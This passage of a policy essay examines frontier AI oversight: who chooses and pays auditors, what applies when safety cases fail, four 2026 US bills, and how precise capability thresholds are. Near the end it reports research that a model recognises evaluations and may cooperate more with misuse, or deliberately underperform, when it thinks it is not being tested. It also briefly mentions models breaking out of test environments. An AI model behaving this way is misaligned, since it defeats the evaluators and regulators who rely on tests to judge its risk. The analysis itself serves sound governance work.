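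The top two levels aren't feasible yet. At the fourth level, an auditor could rule out that the company was deceiving it about anything important. Because no reviewer can do that today, a regulator that accepts a safety case is also trusting the developer to some extent. Penalties for false statements and protection for whistleblowers could make this trust more reasonable.

Brundage and colleagues also want each audit to state the conditions under which its findings hold, and to lapse automatically if a key condition fails, because a change to a filter can make a finding misleading within days. They suggest thorough periodic reviews of things that change slowly, such as governance, extra reviews after a major release or incident, and automatic monitoring of things that change quickly.

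In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a joint assessment of the risks from their internal use of AI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), they gave METR more direct access to private information, and more editorial independence, than earlier outside evaluations had received. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) concludes that California will need a stronger supply of assessors to make its frontier AI law work.

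### Who chooses and pays the reviewer

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed with the US government to each hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. By the same date, they are to set up internal teams to monitor safety and publish a timetable for technical controls. They must set minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors may therefore start work before the standards exist, and the companies will write the standards themselves. The commitments are voluntary and set no deadline for an auditor to finish.

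The companies will also hire their own auditors, so the auditors will have the same reason to be lenient as a railway's assessor, and a company that expects a harsh verdict can look for someone else. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that two of the bills before Congress, the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts, would also rely on independent verification organisations, so the problem won't disappear if auditing becomes compulsory.

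A company can keep a lot of power over outside reviews even when it behaves well. Anthropic had a general right to veto publication of both of METR's reviews. It didn't use it, and METR published some unflattering findings, but METR wants future agreements to let the company remove only sensitive details. According to Anthropic (2026), its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, has been able to request outside reviews of risk reports since April 2026 and must approve the company's choice of reviewers. This is better than leaving the choice to managers, though the Trust had not yet requested a review when Anthropic published its August report. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) goes further in principle, recommending that third parties decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and which arguments are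 adequate.

Good experimental evidence shows that these arrangements matter, though it comes from factories. Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In a two-year experiment published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues changed this for some plants. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other inspectors recheck some of their readings. Auditors under the old system regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. The changes made auditors 80 percent less likely to pass a plant that was breaking the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution.

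The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. Chimney emissions are also easier to recheck than a safety argument, because a second inspector can repeat the measurement, while two competent reviewers may honestly disagree about whether a model could hide its goals. Choosing and paying auditors independently would remove one reason for a lenient verdict, but it would do little for a reviewer who doesn't know how to answer that question.

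Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, public disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors, and for an official body that audits the auditors. The six companies could pay into a common fund now and let someone else assign the auditors. Because so few organisations are qualified, the same auditors would keep being assigned to the same companies, but no company could dismiss its auditor for finding a problem.

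Independence from the safety case's author isn't enough. QinetiQ advised the Ministry of Defence rather than BAE on the Nimrod case, but the ministry also wanted the case finished. Someone reviewing an AI safety case could be in the same position if the government is eager to use a powerful model itself. Reviewers need budgets and jobs that are safe whichever way they decide, and enough time to read the reports.

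## What applies when an argument is rejected or never made

A reviewer with a secure job and enough time will sometimes reject a safety case, and some developers will never submit one. The law then has three main options: require a prescribed list of safeguards, bar the activity, or allow it unless the government proves it is dangerous.

Suppose a new model would earn its developer $10 million a day. A reviewer needs 60 days to study the safety case and currently thinks there is a 30 percent chance the model is dangerous.

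With prescribed safeguards, the developer can release the model immediately, but only to vetted customers and behind strict filters. This might cut its income to $7 million a day, in which case it would lose $180 million during the review, and the public would face whatever danger the safeguards fail to stop. Under a ban, the developer loses $600 million and its customers go without the model, but the public faces no danger from its release. If the government has to prove danger, the developer loses nothing and the public faces the 30 percent chance for two months. If the evidence is still ambiguous on day 60, whichever default is in place continues and in practice becomes the final decision.

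Choosing what applies by default is harder when the product is already in use. A developer can add safeguards to a model on its own servers without cutting customers off, much as a trading desk that fails its tests returns to the standard formula and keeps trading. A provider that loses its argument under Article 52 of the EU AI Act also keeps its model on the market, but has duties to meet. A ban takes away something people may depend on, so officials will hesitate to ban a popular model, even if they would have refused to approve it when it was new.

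American law on dietary supplements shows what can happen when the burden of proof falls on the government. Since 1994, companies have been able to sell most supplements without first proving them safe, and the Food and Drug Administration has to show that a supplement poses an unreasonable risk before banning it. In 1997, the agency proposed limits on ephedra, a herbal stimulant sold for weight loss, but it did not ban ephedra supplements until 2004, after years of reports of heart attacks, strokes and deaths.

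### Refused plans for English high-rises

A ban also has drawbacks, as house-building in England has shown. After the fire at Grenfell Tower in London killed 72 people in 2017, Parliament created a Building Safety Regulator. Since October 2023, developers have needed its approval before starting work on a block of flats at least 18 metres or seven storeys high. The law gives the regulator 12 weeks to decide on a new building and eight weeks for work on an existing one.

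Like Australia's Performance Requirements, England's building regulations mostly describe the results a building must achieve. The government also publishes guidance on common ways to achieve them, but following it doesn't guarantee compliance, and much of it suits ordinary buildings better than complex towers. Applicants therefore have to explain why their design complies. If the regulator refuses an application, the applicant can change the plans, but there is no list of changes that will be enough.

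In 2025 the regulator said that around 70 percent of applications failed to meet the legal requirements or to show how the design complied. That December, a House of Lords committee reported that decisions were taking about nine months on average. A refused applicant has to file again and wait for a new decision. If each decision takes 36 weeks and the architects need eight weeks to revise the plans, a single refusal means a total wait of 80 weeks. Resubmissions also lengthen the queue for other applicants. If 70 of every 100 applicants resubmit once, the regulator has 170 reviews to do for 100 buildings.

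The regulator blamed poor applications, some of which lacked basic information about fire safety. Developers complained that nobody had told them what a good application looked like. Both explanations are plausible, and clearer guidance would help with both problems. In 2025 an industry council worked with the regulator on guidance about what to submit, and the government brought in new leaders and more in-house specialists. Waits for new applications then began to fall.

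Some of the refusals surely prevented dangerous buildings, though nobody knows how many. But the approval process also covered major repairs, including the removal of flammable cladding, so residents had to live with a known hazard while the regulator considered the plan to fix it. An AI law could make this mistake if it required approval for every significant change to a model. A developer that discovered a way around its filters would have to leave the gap open while it waited for permission to close it. The law should allow urgent safety fixes to go ahead at once and require review afterwards.

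In England, the people responsible for an occupied tower must write a safety case report, which the regulator assesses. If the regulator finds the report inadequate, the residents don't have to move out. The regulator can order improvements, and in serious cases it can ask a tribunal to put someone else in charge of the building's safety.

### Four American proposals

Four texts from 2026 would set different defaults for frontier AI in the United States. Three are proposals from members of Congress, and the fourth is a draft that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers and *Politico* published in October. None was law as of 4 December.

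| Text | Status | What a new model needs | If officials do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Introduced on 3 December | Government approval | It stays off the market |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | To meet government safety standards | It can go out if it meets them |
| FRONTIER Act | Revised since its introduction in July | For the largest developers, ongoing assessment by a licensed verifier | It stays available |
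| Anthropic's draft | Leaked in October, partly under revision | Assessment by a registered evaluator | It stays available |

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, whose introduction Targeted News Service records, is the closest to England's system. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime. If the evidence were ambiguous, the developer couldn't release the model, which is the result supporters of safety cases want. But the Act could also create queues like England's, especially since it relies on outside verifiers and few organisations are qualified to do that work. To avoid those queues, the new regulator would need to publish what it expects from applicants before the first one applies.

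The SAFE AI Act began as an outline on 19 November, and a discussion draft has followed. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use or release. Celeste Maloy, the bill's Republican sponsor, says it gives companies "clear rules" and brings in outsiders to check their work (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Jacobs, a Democrat, argues that companies shouldn't write their own rules while their models break out of test environments.

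If the standards are specific, they could serve as a fixed route to compliance. But the Commerce Secretary could still block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous, so meeting the standards wouldn't guarantee release the way a 20-metre walk to the exit satisfies the Australian code. This veto is reasonable while the standards are new and likely to miss things. It would be less of a burden if the Secretary had to say which danger the standards had missed and add it to the standards.

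According to Hashim and colleagues, the draft's biggest problem is that most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model. But during those 18 months the draft, the strongest of the three congressional proposals, would mostly let models go ahead unless the government intervened.

### When benefits outweigh the risk

The FRONTIER Act has changed the most. According to the Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, federal officials would have defined acceptable risk under the bill's June forerunner, and a state or federal attorney general could have gone to court if a verifier found a product too dangerous to release. The version that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July would have let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model directly and would have overridden state laws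 on catastrophic AI risk. Trahan's revision leaves stronger state laws in place, and Obernolte has not formally signed on to it.

Under an unusual safety test in the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a developer's precautions are acceptable if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. Suppose a model will bring $60 billion in benefits and has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a $2 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $20 billion, so the model passes. It would still pass if the chance were 1 in 40. The limits in *Affirmative safety* allowed a risk of no more than 1 in 1,000 for any kind of catastrophe, whatever the benefits.

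A regulator that ignores benefits will refuse too much, since a model that helps researchers cure a disease also saves lives. But the developer has a strong incentive to forecast large benefits, and under this test, doubling the forecast benefits doubles the risk it can take. The benefits may also go mostly to the developer and its customers, while the people who would die in a disaster may never have used the model. Trahan may have changed the test in her revision, which Hashim and colleagues describe as setting no binding federal safety standards.

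In the July version, a licensed verifier would apply the test to each developer that has more than $5 billion in revenue and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on LessWrong, puts the number of such companies at roughly five. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had reported the problem and recommended a sufficient fix that the developer failed to make. The provision is clever because it gives a verifier a reason to be strict even with a paying client.

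The verifier would prescribe corrections but couldn't stop a release. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could suspend or restrict the model only if there were such a risk. If the verifier concluded that a model's risks clearly outweighed its benefits but found no imminent catastrophic risk, the developer would fail the test but the model could stay on the market.

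The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, sees this restraint as a strength because specialists would do the assessing, their methods could change with the technology, and Commerce would intervene only when danger was imminent. *Congress moves at tech pace* calls the July text "a visibility bill at heart", though one with strong enforcement powers. Another LessWrong commentary, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, points out that the official who would run the system appears in a single line of the definitions. That official would have 180 days to write rules for developers' safety frameworks and for licensing verifiers.

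The July text also let officials raise its compute threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it. Some frontier models already fall below that threshold, so the emergency power might not apply to a dangerous model.

### Asking a court to block a model

Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court to suspend a model. It would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control would cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.

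Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that, under Anthropic's draft bill, the court would decide every question without deferring to Commerce or to the independent evaluators. It would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the bill has no matching requirement to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The evaluators could certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Hashim considers the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on security and on models that escape containment.

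*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces and criticises a statement by Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defending the court's role. Cimino argues that the power to halt a model is substantial and that the law should guard against its abuse. He compares the procedure to the one for urgent workplace dangers, and agrees that the bar must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power.

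Mowshowitz replies that workplace accidents are an ordinary danger, whereas a mistake with frontier AI may be impossible to undo. He adds that under the workplace law, a court can issue a temporary order without hearing the employer first. He wants the government to take a dangerous model down first and argue about it afterwards.

The standard of proof matters as much as the speed. If a court required Commerce to show that a disaster was more likely than not, a model with a 40 percent chance of causing one would stay on the market. The court could avoid this by requiring Commerce to show only a serious risk at the emergency stage, and stronger evidence later.

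The July FRONTIER text and Anthropic's draft both put the burden of proof on the government, but they differ on what happens to the model during the argument. According to the Office of Congresswoman Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the Secretary could issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, and the developer could then demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify it. Anthropic's draft would leave the model available until a judge ruled. If the ruling took three weeks and the model was helping people make a weapon, they could keep using the model during that time.

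The October draft does not reliably show everything Anthropic now supports. The company has said it will rewrite the parts that override state laws, and in November *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out newer principles for legislation. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), these include evaluators with the same access as employees and a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

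### Nineteen days without criteria

Anthropic had reason to fear officials who could suspend a model by themselves. In June 2026 President Trump issued an executive order calling for a voluntary framework that would let the government examine top models for up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. One of them, Claude Fable 5, had been on sale for three days. Anthropic restored both on 1 July.

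Export controls are meant to keep sensitive technology from foreign buyers. They contain no test of whether an AI model is safe enough, so Anthropic had no settled criteria to meet and no list of safeguards that would bring its models back. The main export control statute also exempts most decisions from the rules companies normally use to challenge a federal agency in court. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October, Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* described the result as licensing in practice. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about its framework.

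The withdrawal shows that the government can act fast, as any emergency power must. If the models were dangerous, taking them off the market for 19 days did little harm by comparison. But outsiders can't tell whether they were dangerous, or what changed by 1 July, so other developers could learn nothing from the episode. Mowshowitz thinks it permanently damaged relations with American allies and American technology's reputation for reliability. He would prefer a formal power to suspend a model, subject to quick challenge in court.

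The July FRONTIER text would have provided much of that. The Secretary would have had to state the reasons for an order and the conditions for lifting it, and to lift it once the developer met them. Unless the danger was too urgent, the developer would also have had notice and a chance to fix the problem before the order. Federal officials could have restricted a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk only under this section, though an official might still have cited another reason, such as foreign access. Anthropic's draft is similarly ambiguous. Stanciuc reports that it would bar any other agency or official from suspending a model, but Cimino says it wouldn't replace export controls, and if he is right, the events of June could happen again.

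An order to suspend a model also works only if the developer can carry it out. The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) describes a bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. Such controls do not work on downloaded weights, so a regulator who doubts a model's safety has to decide before the developer releases the weights.

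### When the reviewer runs out of time

A deadline protects developers from slow officials, but the law must also specify what happens if officials miss it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed framework that would require an evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, before each release. CAISI couldn't block a model, and the developer could release it if CAISI didn't finish in time, so the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to complete evaluations.

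Suppose five developers each release four models a year, and a team needs three weeks to evaluate one. Evaluating all 20 models would take 60 weeks. One team working 48 weeks a year would finish 16, and four models would be released without an evaluation. Developers in a race tend to release models at about the same time, so the real number would probably be higher. A developer that wanted to avoid scrutiny could also send its documents late or choose a busy month.

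If a missed deadline counted as refusal, an understaffed office could stop a safe model without giving a reason. England takes a middle course for building applications, where the applicant can ask the responsible government minister to decide if the Building Safety Regulator misses its deadline. Many applicants have agreed to wait longer instead. For frontier AI, a missed deadline could trigger the fixed safeguards, so the developer could release the model in a restricted form and the public would still have some protection. The review period should start only when the application is complete, and should pause while the reviewer waits for the developer's answers.

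### Second attempts and partial approval

Developers whose safety cases fail will try again. A new application is useful if they have fixed the problem, but it also gives a bad case another chance to be accepted. A regulator can reduce this risk by keeping the same reviewers, publishing their reasons for refusal, and requiring the developer to show what has changed. The second review can then focus on the defect and its repair, and should be quicker.

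Under the July FRONTIER text, a final order would expire after 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a fresh finding. To keep a dangerous model off the market for a year, the Secretary would have to issue a provisional order, a final order and three renewals. The expiry guards against officials who forget about an order or keep it going out of spite. But a model doesn't become safer because 90 days have passed, and a new Secretary could let the order lapse without explaining why. A better rule would keep the review every 90 days but leave the order in force until someone showed that the danger had gone.

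An English developer has to ask the regulator for an internal review before appealing to a tribunal. Under the July FRONTIER text, an AI developer could appeal from the Secretary's hearing to a federal court in Washington. Judges are good at deciding whether officials considered the evidence and followed their own rules, but they are less well placed to decide whether a model is hiding its abilities. This is a reason to give the agency's technical findings more weight than Anthropic's draft would.

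Many disputes needn't end in complete refusal. England's regulator can approve plans in stages, or on condition that the developer supplies certain details later. An AI reviewer could likewise allow a model to answer questions but not to act by itself. Conditional approval can be risky, however, if the missing evidence is essential. A plan for a tower can wait for details of its door handles, but not for proof that smoke will stay out of its only staircase. Similarly, an AI developer could send its final user manual after release, but its test of whether the model's filters work has to come first.

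### Legal limits on approval

American courts have long allowed officials to act in an emergency before holding a hearing. In 1908 the Supreme Court ruled that Chicago could seize and destroy rotten food without a prior hearing, because the owner could sue afterwards. In 1950 it allowed federal officials to seize allegedly mislabelled vitamins on the same principle. A temporary order against an AI model would therefore probably not violate due process just because the hearing came later, though courts would be less tolerant of a long suspension without a hearing.

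Freedom of speech is a bigger obstacle to a system of prior approval. Maryland required film-makers to submit their films to censors, and in 1965 the Supreme Court held that the censors had to carry the burden of proof, decide quickly and get a prompt ruling from a court. Safety cases are attractive because they put the burden of proof on the applicant, but the Constitution could prohibit that if courts treated the release of a model as speech.

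It is uncertain whether they would. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that licensing the export of encryption code was an unconstitutional restraint on speech, but it withdrew the opinion to rehear the case and never settled the matter. Model weights look less like speech than code does, because no person can read billions of numbers and understand them. A licensing law would be easier to defend if it regulated what a model can do, such as breaking into a computer, and not the opinions it expresses.

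American courts have repeatedly struck down permit systems that gave officials unlimited discretion over speech. A fixed route with published safeguards would limit officials' discretion, and a court could check whether a developer had adopted those safeguards.

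## Whether capability thresholds are precise enough to be fixed criteria

A court can easily check whether a developer has adopted a published safeguard. If the duty to adopt it begins only when a model reaches a capability threshold, it is harder to check whether the duty applied. Such a threshold can serve as a fixed criterion only if honest assessors working separately would nearly always agree on whether a model has reached it. Training compute thresholds come close to meeting this standard, as would thresholds for perplexity on a common text, but capability thresholds are less likely to meet it. Even the Frontier Model Forum, which favours capability thresholds, lists how to tell when a model has crossed one as an open question.

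### One threshold from wording to verdict

Anthropic's policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower, CB-1, concerns known weapons and people with basic technical training, and the upper, CB-2, concerns new weapons. Until spring 2026, a model crossed CB-2 if it could "significantly help" threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, to make and use weapons far more destructive than Covid-19. One assessor might count a good summary of the scientific literature as significant help, while another might count only help without which the team would fail.

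*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic ran into this problem in its April 2026 system card (a published report on a model's tests) for Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic conceded that if one took the CB-2 wording "at face value", Opus 4.7 and "many models already" gave significant help. It still judged that Opus 4.7 had not crossed the threshold, because such a literal reading "does not map on to the safety risks" its policy addresses. An outside assessor who applied the published wording literally would have reached the opposite verdict. Anthropic also found it hard to be confident about whether a model passes CB-1. The paper concludes that Anthropic treats its own wording as a poor proxy for the risk.

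Anthropic then rewrote CB-2. Under the new wording, given in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, a model crosses the threshold if it can "functionally substitute" for the rare experts whom a team would otherwise have to recruit. According to the footnotes, the team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, the world has perhaps hundreds of these rare experts, and the comparison is with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. This wording is more precise, but an assessor still has to decide how much of an expert's work a model must do before it counts as a substitute.

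Anthropic calls the change a clarification. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a commentary on LessWrong, argues that it raises the threshold, so a model below the new one might have crossed the old one. The new wording does seem to require that a model provide more help, but it also covers less destructive weapons, comparable to Covid-19 rather than far worse. The difference mattered for Anthropic's next major model, Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic thought that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", which sounds very much like the old threshold. It judged that the model fell short of the new one, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

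Better wording matters more because the tests don't settle whether a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic gave Opus 4.8 two automated tests relevant to CB-2. In one, the model receives measurements of some RNA sequences, predicts how well others will work, and designs better ones. Anthropic compares its scores with those of 57 people who work in machine learning for biology, and considers a result notable if the model's average beats 75 percent of them. Opus 4.8 fell short of that level on design but beat 90 percent of the people on prediction. In the other test, the model predicts which changes to a virus's shell still allow it to assemble. Opus 4.8 exceeded the notable level on this test too.

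Two of the three results were therefore above Anthropic's cutoffs, but Anthropic still concluded that the model had not crossed CB-2. It describes both tests as early indicators that are necessary but insufficient. Anthropic based its conclusion on a comparison with Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model from April, which it had judged to be below the threshold because of weaknesses in open-ended scientific reasoning, strategic judgement and choosing between hypotheses. Because Opus 4.8 was weaker overall, Anthropic skipped the more expensive trials with human participants.

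The comparison is reasonable, but it relies on someone's judgment of the stronger model. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside commentary on the later Claude Mythos 5.1, agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2. It also finds that the verdict depends heavily on subjective evaluations by perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed help with chemical weapons, and that Anthropic disclosed no outside check. If three experts split two to one, one of them changing their mind could reverse the majority.

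### Three companies with similar words

Anterola and colleagues compared Anthropic's thresholds with those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The table paraphrases the versions they used, which date from April 2025 to April 2026.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known biological weapons | Significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds | Meaningful help for novices, compared with the tools of 2021 | Help for actors with low to medium resources that adds severe expected harm |
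| Hacking | No threshold | Automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finding and exploiting useful flaws | Help with high-impact attacks that adds severe expected harm |
| AI research | Progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because of automation | A generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Progress substantially faster than in the past |

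The companies' biological thresholds look much alike, but Anterola and colleagues warn that the agreement is "only textual". OpenAI compares a model with what people could do using the tools of 2021, whereas Anthropic's comparison for Opus 4.8 also let people use the AI models of 2023, so the same model could give meaningful help by OpenAI's standard but little by Anthropic's.

AI companies also use different tests. Anthropic runs trials in which people write laboratory protocols with and without a model's help, and nobody outside the company can repeat them. Claude Opus 4 multiplied people's scores by 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just below the threshold of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small and the published figures had no margins of error, so the gap between 1.97 and 2 may be due to chance.

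The companies have also reached different verdicts. Anthropic applied its CB-1 safeguards to Opus 4 as a precaution, and OpenAI took precautionary measures with GPT-5 although it had no "definitive evidence" that the model met its threshold. Google DeepMind judged Gemini 3 Pro to be below its own threshold. Gemini may have been less dangerous, but the three verdicts don't establish that, because the companies were asking different questions.

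In April 2026 OpenAI judged that GPT-5.5 met its threshold for hacking, added safeguards and started a trusted access programme. Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 on the same simulated attack, but it crossed no threshold because Anthropic's policy didn't have one for hacking. Anthropic still gave the public some protection by keeping Mythos Preview off general release, but it was free to decide otherwise.

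The thresholds for AI research, by contrast, look different but nearly match. One is five times the normal rate of progress for three months, which brings 15 months of progress, a gain of 12 months. Anthropic's is double the normal rate for a year, which brings 24 months of progress, also a gain of 12. Anterola and colleagues therefore propose a common minimum of five times the normal rate for at least three months, measured with an index that combines many AI benchmarks. Mythos Preview scored 161 on Anthropic's version of the index, 16 points more than Opus 4.5 had scored 134 days earlier. That is about 44 points a year, or 2.7 times the earlier rate of 16, which is well below the proposed minimum but would exceed Anthropic's threshold if it continued for a year. A model can therefore meet one threshold and not the other, even when both represent the same gain.

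### A formula for expected harm

To make thresholds comparable, Anterola and colleagues convert them into expected harm. For each kind of attack, they calculate

expected harm = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts in a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm from a success. They do this with and without the AI model, take the difference, and add up the results for all kinds of attack. They then multiply by a factor for how many people can use the model and how freely. The factor is 1 for a model that anyone can use through the developer's servers, 2 for one whose weights anyone can download, and far below 1 for one that only vetted customers can use.

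For ransomware attacks on large companies, the study assumes 50,000 attempts a year without AI, of which half succeed and cost $4 million each, for a total of $100 billion. It assumes a model like Mythos Preview would add 5,000 attempts, of which 60 percent would succeed. The added harm is 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $12 billion a year. Adding nine other kinds of attack brings this to $68 billion with public access, but only about $0.3 billion with vetted customers. If a regulator would accept at most $1 billion, the developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 percent of the public-access level.

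This is an improvement on "significant help" because assessors must state which attackers, attacks and customers they are assuming. It also gives safeguards a target that auditors could test. But the researchers stress that the inputs are mostly their own estimates. The 60 percent is the share of runs in which Mythos Preview completed the simulated attack. When they instead multiply the estimated chances of success at each stage of an attack, they get 8.4 percent, which would reduce the $12 billion to $1.7 billion. They do not resolve this sevenfold difference.

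Under this formula, a limit of $1 billion would also have caught weaker models, because most of the $68 billion comes from phishing and other common crimes. The study's figures give about $50 billion even for a model that never completes the simulated attack. The total leaves out how much AI helps defenders, which may be considerable for ordinary phishing.

The formula produces no number for biological weapons. Researchers can correct a bad estimate of cyberattack risk against records because hackers attack companies every day, but there are almost no sophisticated biological attacks to learn from. A biological attack must also succeed at several stages, some of which depend on materials and practical skill, and its overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. Suppose a model raises the chance of planning an attack correctly from 50 to 100 percent, but the remaining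 stages together succeed only 1 percent of the time. The overall chance rises from 0.5 to 1 percent, far less than the model's perfect score on planning might suggest. Anterola and colleagues found no biological test that covers the whole process, is still difficult for the best models, and is trusted by several companies, so they describe what a common threshold would need without setting one.

### A line at the first success

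Under the proposed minimum for hacking, which doesn't depend on the dollar figures, a model would need stronger safeguards once it completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network using no more than 100 million tokens. No model did this before 2026. GPT-5.5 then succeeded in two of ten runs and Mythos Preview in six of ten.

Two assessors can easily agree on whether a run succeeded, so this criterion is much more precise than any of the companies' wording. They can still disagree about a model near the threshold. If its true success rate is 5 percent, it has a 40 percent chance of at least one success in ten runs, so two assessors who each do ten runs will reach different verdicts almost half the time. Anterola and colleagues try to keep one lucky run from deciding the result by requiring the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero. But with the method they specify, a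 single success always puts it above zero, so one lucky run can still decide the result.

A regulator could fix this by requiring more runs and more than one success. The problem is also limited to models near the threshold, since a model that succeeds 60 percent of the time would fail ten runs in a row only about once in 10,000 tests. The token limit may matter more, because models succeed more often when given more tokens, and researchers haven't yet found a point where the gains stop. A model that fails every run within the limit might succeed for a criminal who lets it use more tokens.

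### What the numbers in company policies capture

Some developers have published their own numerical limits. In its August 2025 risk management framework, xAI said it would deploy a system only if the system answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries on subjects such as biological weapons. It also required a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, which tests whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise treats as true.

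These limits are precise enough, because anyone with the questions and the marking rules could apply them. But the first limit measures how often a system refuses, and a dangerous model can refuse often. A very capable model that answers 4 percent of the queries passes, even though a weak model that answers 6 percent fails. If a user rewords a forbidden question 20 times, and each version has an independent 4 percent chance of getting an answer, the user has a 56 percent chance of getting at least one. The MASK limit is generous, and even a perfectly honest model could give dangerous help to someone who asked for it.

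In 2024 the coding start-up Magic promised to begin a full set of tests for dangerous abilities once its models scored above 50 percent on LiveCodeBench, a public set of programming problems. Skill at ordinary programming is only loosely related to danger, but this matters less when a company uses the score only to decide when to start those tests.

Anthropic also publishes numbers for its CB-1 tests. On a set of virology questions with images, it considers a score notable if the model matches the experts' average of 22.1 percent. Opus 4.8 scored 47 percent. This is good evidence of knowledge, but answering questions about laboratory work is different from doing it, and Anthropic doesn't treat the score as settling whether the model meets the CB-1 threshold.

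### Tests that wear out

A numerical threshold is useful only while the test can distinguish models above it from models below it. According to Anterola and colleagues, models have reached the ceiling on a set of long questions OpenAI uses about biological threats, and on Cybench, a common hacking test. A test with scores at its ceiling can show that a model has passed an old threshold, but not by how much.

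METR faces the same difficulty with its time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Its *February 2026 progress report* notes that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, extending the longest task from eight hours to 32 keeps the test ahead of models for only about seven more months. People also have to attempt each new task to establish how long it takes, and tasks whose results are hard to score leave more room for disagreement.

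Even a fresh test can give misleading results if it is graded wrongly. In one of Anthropic's tests, models try to get orders for dangerous DNA past suppliers' screening. The automatic grader gave Opus 4.8 credit for seven of ten pathogens and the generally stronger Mythos Preview credit for none. Anthropic thinks the grader wrongly penalised a reasonable approach by Mythos Preview, and it doesn't use this test to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. An assessor who applied a fixed line to the raw scores would have wrongly ranked Opus 4.8 above Mythos Preview.

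A model may also recognise a test. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* reports that when AISI asked Opus 4.8 to tell evaluations from records of real use, it was right 79 percent of the time, up from 68 percent for Opus 4.7. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test, the model became somewhat more willing to cooperate with misuse. Suppressing an unrelated signal also had some effect, so the cause isn't certain. If the effect is real, a limit like xAI's is vulnerable because a model may refuse more often in tests than in real use. A limit on dangerous ability is also vulnerable, because a model that recognises the test may do worse on purpose. Anterola and colleagues mention this as one possible reason for the dip in Opus 4.6's results.

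### Drawing the line well below danger

Defenders of fixed thresholds can accept most of this, because nobody needs to know exactly where danger begins if the threshold is set far enough below it. A speed limit of 20 miles per hour outside a school is precise, even though nobody can say at what speed driving there becomes too dangerous.

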